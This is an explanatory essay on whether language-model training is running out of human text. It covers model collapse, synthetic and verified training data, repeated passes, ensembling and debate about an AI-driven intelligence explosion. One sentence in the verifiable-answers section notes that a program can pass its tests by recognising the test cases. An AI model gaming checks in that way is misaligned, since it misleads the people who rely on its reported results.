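Suppose an item makes up one in a thousand of the examples, and each model writes a thousand examples for the next. The chance that the item is missing after one generation is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After ten generations it is about 84%. Common items last much longer, so the text still reads well at first, and it is easy to miss that unusual subjects and opinions are disappearing. Later the range narrows until most of the output is alike. Models also make errors because their design and training are imperfect, and each generation learns the previous one's errors along with its knowledge.

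The team demonstrated this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers have no reason to throw away the human text. In their experiments, small language models trained on children's stories got steadily worse when new data replaced the old data in each generation, but not when it was added to the old data.

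They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation adds a batch of random error. If new data replaces old, the errors add up, so after *n* generations the total is *n* times the original. If the data accumulates in equal batches, the batch from generation *i* is only 1/*i* of the pool, and it contributes 1/*i*² of the original error. The total is then at most

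1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the original, however many generations follow.

The web resembles the second policy more than the first, because old pages stay in archives when new ones appear. So a sudden collapse of future models seems unlikely. But the proof covers random errors, and a habit that all models share would not average out. Such habits already appear on the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had become nearly three times as common since 2023. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among AI-written websites than among the rest. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors, though most Americans they surveyed expected one.

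The optimistic argument also requires much more than avoiding collapse. Under the second policy, the error stays below a ceiling, but it doesn't fall as it would with the same amount of fresh human text. A developer could therefore add a thousand trillion machine-written tokens and avoid collapse without improving the model.

### Generating text for pretraining

A model cannot discover new facts about the world by rewriting its training data, but it can make the existing material easier to learn, as a textbook does with research papers. Developers already rely on this. Arcee, for example, had models rephrase existing text to produce nearly half of Trinity Large's training set.

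Rephrasing often relies on a stronger "teacher" model. The gain is then hard to interpret, because the student model may only be copying what the teacher knows. According to the review of earlier work in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one such project reported that generated text was up to seven times as effective as real text, but students of this kind soon level off near their teacher's ability. A developer who already has the best model has no stronger teacher to use.

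Yang and colleagues, at Apple and Stanford, therefore tested whether a model could benefit from text generated without a stronger model. They searched a training set for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained the model to write the second document from the first. They then had it write new related documents for those in the training set. The extra information comes from relations between documents, which ordinary pretraining largely ignores because it treats each document separately.

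They compared three models of 3 billion parameters, all of which read 200 billion tokens in total:

| Training text | Average accuracy on six question sets |
|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, read 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same 10 billion read 12.5 times, plus 75 billion generated tokens | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The generated text delivered 42% of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have brought. In a larger test, with 50 billion real tokens, 125 billion generated ones and a trillion tokens of training, it delivered 48%. Both gains were small in that test, at 0.8 percentage points for the generated text and 1.7 for the extra real text. The comparison was also easier for the generated text, because Yang and colleagues had only 482 billion different tokens for the model given the most real text.

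If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of distinct text, 42% of the gain from a 20-fold increase equals the gain from about a 3.5-fold increase (20^0.42). The true figure may be lower, because the first few doublings of distinct text probably help most when a model would otherwise read the same pages 20 times. Multiplying the effective stock by 3.5 would give about 1,050 trillion tokens, still short of the 1,500 trillion for Hage's model. Nobody knows whether a result from a 3-billion-parameter model holds for a model thousands of times larger.

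The generated documents also contained more mistakes. In the smaller test, an automatic check found factual errors in 15% of them, compared with 1.8% of the real ones. The share fell to 9% in the larger test, so a better model may write more reliable training data. In one example, the model turned a forum post about San Diego coffeehouses into a guide that praised a café the original poster had criticised. The guide also stated that the city had just under 100 coffee shops, almost half of them on one avenue, a claim that nothing in the training procedure checked.

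### Problems with answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, software can check a model's work. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. A developer can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it only on the successes.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts. In 500 attempts it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and the checker shows which attempts succeeded. The model is then trained only on those, because training it on everything it writes would teach it mostly wrong answers. Picking out one attempt in 100 supplies about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) of information that the model didn't have. After this training, it may solve the same kind of problem once in ten attempts and be ready to train on harder ones. More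 computing power allows more attempts, which produce more correct solutions.

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself and surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo, including those that had studied human games. It could learn this way because the rules of Go determine who has won.

Models are now helping to produce mathematics that was not in their training data, which extends the evidence beyond games. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Dolezal and colleagues also expect the training stages after pretraining to largely avoid model collapse, because developers generate fresh data for them or collect it from an environment in which the model acts.

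A checker can confirm only the property it tests. A program can pass its tests by recognising the test cases, and a proof can pass a proof checker even if the theorem isn't worth proving. Someone also has to supply problems of the right difficulty, since a model learns nothing new from problems it always solves and has no successes to learn from when it never solves them. No such test exists for most writing. Nobody has a program that can decide whether a biography is fair or a piece of advice is wise, and a second model that grades the first may make the same mistakes.

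Agents somewhat widen the range of machine-written text that can add new information. When an agent runs an experiment, or tries to book a train and fails, it gets a result it did not write. Such results are new information in the same sense as a checker's verdict, but many arrive only as fast as the experiment or the booking system allows.

### The trade in old books

Developers still go to some trouble to get human-written text. A bookseller who received an order for about 1,000 books in July 2026 hid a tracking device in one of them for *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026). The tracked book ended up at an Amazon site in Las Vegas, where workers cut the bindings off books to scan the pages faster. Amazon confirmed only that it buys books "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use".

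Some buyers seem to want books from just before ChatGPT. A Dutch antiquarian bookseller received a request for 3,001 titles, mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021 (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam or phishing'*). The sender wrote on behalf of a company called 2077AI and asked about shipping to China, but didn't mention AI training. Sataua also describes court records from 2025 showing that Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books.

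Maiberg points out that a book printed before 2022 is sure to be free of AI text, though this is his explanation, not Amazon's. He also mentions two simpler reasons to buy books: much of their text is not online, and it is already well organised. Not every sign of demand is reliable. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb, a book database, advertised bulk orders of printed books for AI training, then withdrew the offer and described it as a test of market interest. ISBNdb said it had never bought or sold a book.

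A million books of 100,000 tokens each contain 0.1 trillion tokens, which is 0.3% of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro and tiny compared with what models can write. If developers thought machine-written text could fully replace human text, they would have little reason to buy books in bulk and cut them up for so few tokens.

### When the doubling argument would hold again

A new version of Hage's argument would leave out the web. Computing power grows exponentially, models use some of it to write text, and other models train on that text. Under the 2022 scaling law, the need for data grows as the square root of compute. If a developer devotes a fixed share of compute to writing and uses a model of constant size, the amount of text grows in proportion to compute. A hundredfold increase in compute then yields a hundred times as much text when only ten times as much is needed, so nine-tenths of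 the text could be worthless. If the model that writes grows along with the one in training, text and need both grow tenfold, and any decline in quality would leave the developer short of useful text.

Machine-written text can restore exponential growth only if each new batch keeps improving the model. Rewriting a fixed collection probably won't do this, since the collection contains only so much to learn, and the gains in the experiment by Yang and colleagues were much smaller than those from new human text. Training on checked solutions keeps improving the model as long as developers can find harder problems and the model solves some of them.

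The skills would also have to carry over to subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. If practice on proofs and programs makes a model reason better about everything, computing power could replace much of the missing text. If the model gets better only at proofs and programs, its knowledge of history, law and everyday life would still depend on what people write.

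## Learning more from the same text

Every estimate of demand so far assumes that a more capable model needs more text. The 2022 scaling law builds in this assumption because it describes models trained on each token about once. A developer with plenty of computing power but too little text could instead train on the same text many times, make the model much larger, or train several models and combine their predictions. If these methods work well enough, the web may not need to grow to supply enough data.

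### What rereading is worth

The standard study of rereading is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Muennighoff and colleagues (2023). They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, including repeats. Four passes over a text gave almost the same prediction error as reading four times as much fresh text. Further passes helped less and less, until extra ones were worth nothing. Their formula is

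effective data = *U* + *U* × *k* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*k*)),

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *k* is a constant of about 15 that sets how quickly repeats lose their value.

| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 8 | 6.6 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

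Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock by multiplying the distinct text by 3 to 5, which corresponds to about three to six passes. Hage suggested training 30 to 40 times as long on GPT-3's crawl text. By this formula, that would be worth only 21 to 25 times GPT-3's use of the crawl.

The formula implies that an extra pass never does harm, but Kim and colleagues found that it can. They point out that Muennighoff's team had also seen models get worse, and had left out most of those runs when fitting the formula. This weakens the formula's support for Hage's forecast. With unlimited passes, the formula would make the indexed web's 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, good text worth 960 to 1,600 trillion, and his model needs 1,500 trillion, which is near the top of that range.

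### Why too many passes make a model worse

Kim and colleagues, at Stanford, limited their training data to 200 million tokens of web text but set no limit on compute. They measured each model's error on text it had not been trained on. The error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. An error of 3.4 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about one in 30.

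With the usual settings, a model with 300 million parameters improved over the first passes through the text and then got worse. Using ten times as many parameters lowered the error by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The cause is overfitting. These models have more parameters than the text has tokens, so they can memorise much of it. Suppose one page mentions a dentist in Leeds called Marguerite. At first, the model lowers its error by learning how sentences about dentists usually go. After many passes, it can lower its error further by memorising the name on this page. This doesn't help it predict other pages, and it may make the model too confident in predicting "Marguerite" when the text is about a different dentist in Leeds.

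The standard remedy is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step of training. The parameters behind a general pattern recover because many passages reinforce it, while those that store Marguerite's name tend to keep shrinking because it appears on only one page. Kim and colleagues trace the common weight decay setting of 0.1 to GPT-3. They found that the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for their two largest. The best number of passes was 16 for the smaller models and 8 for the larger ones.

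With these settings, larger models were always better. The error followed

error = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 3.60 for 300 million parameters and 3.47 for 1.4 billion. However large the model becomes, its error never falls below 3.43. More parameters can therefore make up for missing text only up to a point.

### Averaging several models

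Kim and colleagues got below that limit by training the same model several times, with different random starting values and the text in a different order, then averaging the predictions. According to a theory they cite, this helps because a text often contains several clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to rely on one of them. Separately trained models rely on different clues, so the average uses more of them.

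Three models of 300 million parameters together already did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. As more models were added, the error approached 3.34. It approached 3.27 when each model was trained with less weight decay and more passes over the text. These changes made each model overfit more, but the models' averaged predictions still improved.

Finally, the team estimated the error if both the size and the number of models grew without limit. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that error, even with unlimited compute.

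Running many models for every answer would take a lot of computation, but a single model can learn from their combined predictions. Kim and colleagues trained one 300-million-parameter model this way from eight others, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging the eight models' predictions.

### Hiding words, and diffusion models

Blanking out some of the words in a passage can also make it harder for a model to memorise. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues tested this by training models on each passage twice, once as written and once with random tokens blanked out. If the dentist's town is blanked out on one pass and her profession on the next, the model can't rely on either clue to predict her name.

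The experiments used 100 million distinct tokens and already included strong weight decay. Blanking out tokens lowered the error of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317 and improved its scores on six of eight measures of question answering. The estimated benefit was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much distinct text. The method helped larger models more, as one would expect if they memorise better.

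Diffusion language models are built around the same idea. During training, a random share of the tokens in a passage is hidden, and the model predicts them from the rest, on both sides. Each pass therefore sets a different puzzle. In 2025, two teams, one led by Jinjie Ni and the other by Mihir Prabhudesai, reported that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when text was scarce and both read it many times. Both teams used the usual weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger weight decay, using models of 257 million parameters:

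| | Error with usual weight decay | Error with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared. Its figures are upper limits on its error, so it isn't necessarily worse at 3.48. Most of the 2025 result seems to have come from the ordinary models overfitting, which strong weight decay prevents.

Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when text is scarce. The formula implies that a shortage of text reduces every model's performance by the same amount, but in their experiments it reduced larger models' performance more. The earlier estimate that developers could gain the equivalent of 100 times more compute by adding parameters without adding text is probably too high, because it relies on this formula.

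### From 200 million tokens to trillions

These experiments are tiny. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 165,000 times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues had, and Grok 4 took roughly 40 million times as much compute as their largest single run. Kim and colleagues also fitted curves to larger amounts of text, and these curves predict that the saving will persist, but this is still a very long extrapolation.

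The Stanford method also needs far more compute per token of text than developers use now. The largest Stanford model had seven parameters per distinct token, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens for each parameter active at a time. Matching the Stanford ratio with DeepSeek's text would require a model with about 230 trillion parameters. Training it for eight passes over the text would take about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 700 times the compute used for Grok 4. DeepSeek chose to train a small model on a lot of text, which suggests that compute is still scarcer for it than text.

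If the full saving did carry over, the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens would be worth about 1,550 trillion, just enough for Hage's model. But training one model at the Stanford ratio on the 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens behind that stock would take 1.2 to 3.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, two to five times what Hage allowed for the whole project. At his assumed rate of falling costs, that would delay the model by one to three years, and averaging eight such models would add another four years. The date would move from 2038 to between 2043 and 2045, about a decade earlier than if developers waited for enough new text, with the supply doubling every five years. In practice the saving would be smaller, since the factor of 5.17 assumes unlimited compute.

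The results are more immediately useful for subjects and languages with little text. Open collections of Somali text, for example, are only about three times the size of the one Kim and colleagues used. The team also tested the method on mathematics by training an existing model further on mathematical web pages. With repeated passes and averaging, 4 billion tokens gave better results than the usual method with 73 billion.

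### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from the web by selecting text more carefully. Patel and Han (2026) measured how much this has helped in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a published method of building models and a public training set from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two. By 2025, better training sets had cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten question sets by a factor of 12, and better methods of building models had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

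Filtering saves compute more clearly than it saves text, since a developer who is short of text can't easily discard most of a crawl. Patel and Han note that heavy filtering would force a developer to make dozens of passes over the remaining text, and they cite evidence that this works less well than using more text of lower average quality. They also suspect that large models benefit less from filtering, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

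They warn that if machine-written text adds little, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because nobody can keep improving a fixed collection of text forever. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

### Falling error at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published evidence from much larger models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the prediction errors of OpenAI's models after pretraining, measured as log-perplexity. This is the same average of −ln *p* as before, calculated on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability a model assigned to the right token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

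METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, put the break between them in February 2026. The error fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes one year at the later rate.

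If a shortage of text had already been limiting OpenAI, the error should have levelled off. Scaling laws also predict that progress will slow when compute grows at a steady rate. So something else must have changed, unless the break is a measurement artefact.

But the data don't show that OpenAI learned more from the same text. The company hasn't published how many tokens these models read, how many were distinct, or how many were written by machines. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that the chart doesn't show training compute either. Adding more code to the training set could also lower the error on code without making the model better at predicting other text.

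One fairly ordinary explanation for the timing is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, as gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On this account, the company fixed its problems around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research, and used computing power it already had for several larger runs. That would produce a sudden break without any new ability to learn from less text. gw offers this as a baseline for judging other explanations, not as an established fact.

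OpenAI admits that the sample of code used for this measurement is small, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post also reports a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Nobody knows the lowest possible error on this code either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the limitations that Pachocki himself raised. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the removable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only a sixth if it is zero. With an exponent of 0.34 for both parameters and data, that improvement would normally require about seven times as much of each in the first case and only 1.7 times as much in the second. We therefore can't use the curve to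 estimate, even roughly, how much extra text the improvement was equivalent to.

The results also came too early to test the forecast of a shortage. Epoch's median date for a training run that uses the full effective stock is 2028, so rapid progress in 2026 does not rule out a serious shortage two years later.

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is more informative about whether capable models need ever more text. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a clearer example from two other OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same error after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure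 rewards success.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law study, published a similar falling curve for his company's models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Capability can therefore grow for years while pretraining hardly improves, although all these models were first trained on an enormous amount of text.

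### Whether a shortage would stop rapid progress

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, goes further and argues that AI itself could remove the data shortage. It concerns a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI software, and each improvement speeds up the next, without needing many more chips. The paper distinguishes three kinds of data shortage that are often confused.

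| Shortage | Example of what is missing | Expected effect on the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More text like Wikipedia | Not significant |
| Quality | Better worked solutions to hard problems | Slower once AI surpasses the best human examples |
| Coverage | How to operate the machines in a particular factory | Slower once AI uses techniques that people have not written about |

Hage's argument is only about the quantity of data. Forethought dismisses the data shortage because software progress means getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment, so running more experiments doesn't require more text.

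Quality is a harder problem. Developers can now pay experts for demonstrations, or have models imitate software that people have built, but once AI is better than the experts, it must produce better examples itself. Coverage is a similar problem. Today's models understand their own design partly because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. When an AI invents a new design to replace it, there will be no existing text about the new one, and a few papers by the AI won't be enough to teach it to the next model.

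Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing it from accelerating. If each step was going to be shorter than the last, it still will be if every step takes 50% longer. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion. At the end of it, AI should learn new tasks from as few examples as people do. To teach it a job, 1,000 people could record their work for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience.

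Forethought concedes that limited text is already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that a lack of suitable data might significantly delay the point at which AI can do AI research. It also says it is unclear how much better language models have become at learning from fewer examples. This uncertainty weakens the argument that better software will let developers use less text. Training text grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so past progress gives little direct evidence for that argument. In Patel and Han's experiments, about two-thirds of the efficiency gain, measured in doublings, came from better training sets, so an AI that redesigned only the model would be extending the smaller part of the trend.

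A more serious objection is that many improvements work well only at large scale. A new design might barely help a small model but greatly help a large one. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growing training runs, an explosion that can't rely on such growth might never accelerate. Forethought accepts that this "could very plausibly block" the explosion, but classes it as a shortage of compute. If the larger runs also need more text to show the benefit, the problem is also a shortage of text.

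In November, Davidson (2026) accepted the objection in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but judged its effect small. He reasons that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow relatively little in that time, so the measurements should include little of the benefit that comes from scale. His argument depends on a guess about how the companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data needed to check it.

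Even if he is right, the explosion can begin only after AI has learned to do research about as well as people. Forethought thinks a shortage of data may delay this step, especially if skills learned by reinforcement learning carry over poorly to other kinds of task. The missing data would then be records of how researchers choose experiments and recognise mistakes. People rarely write this down, and a larger web would not necessarily contain it.
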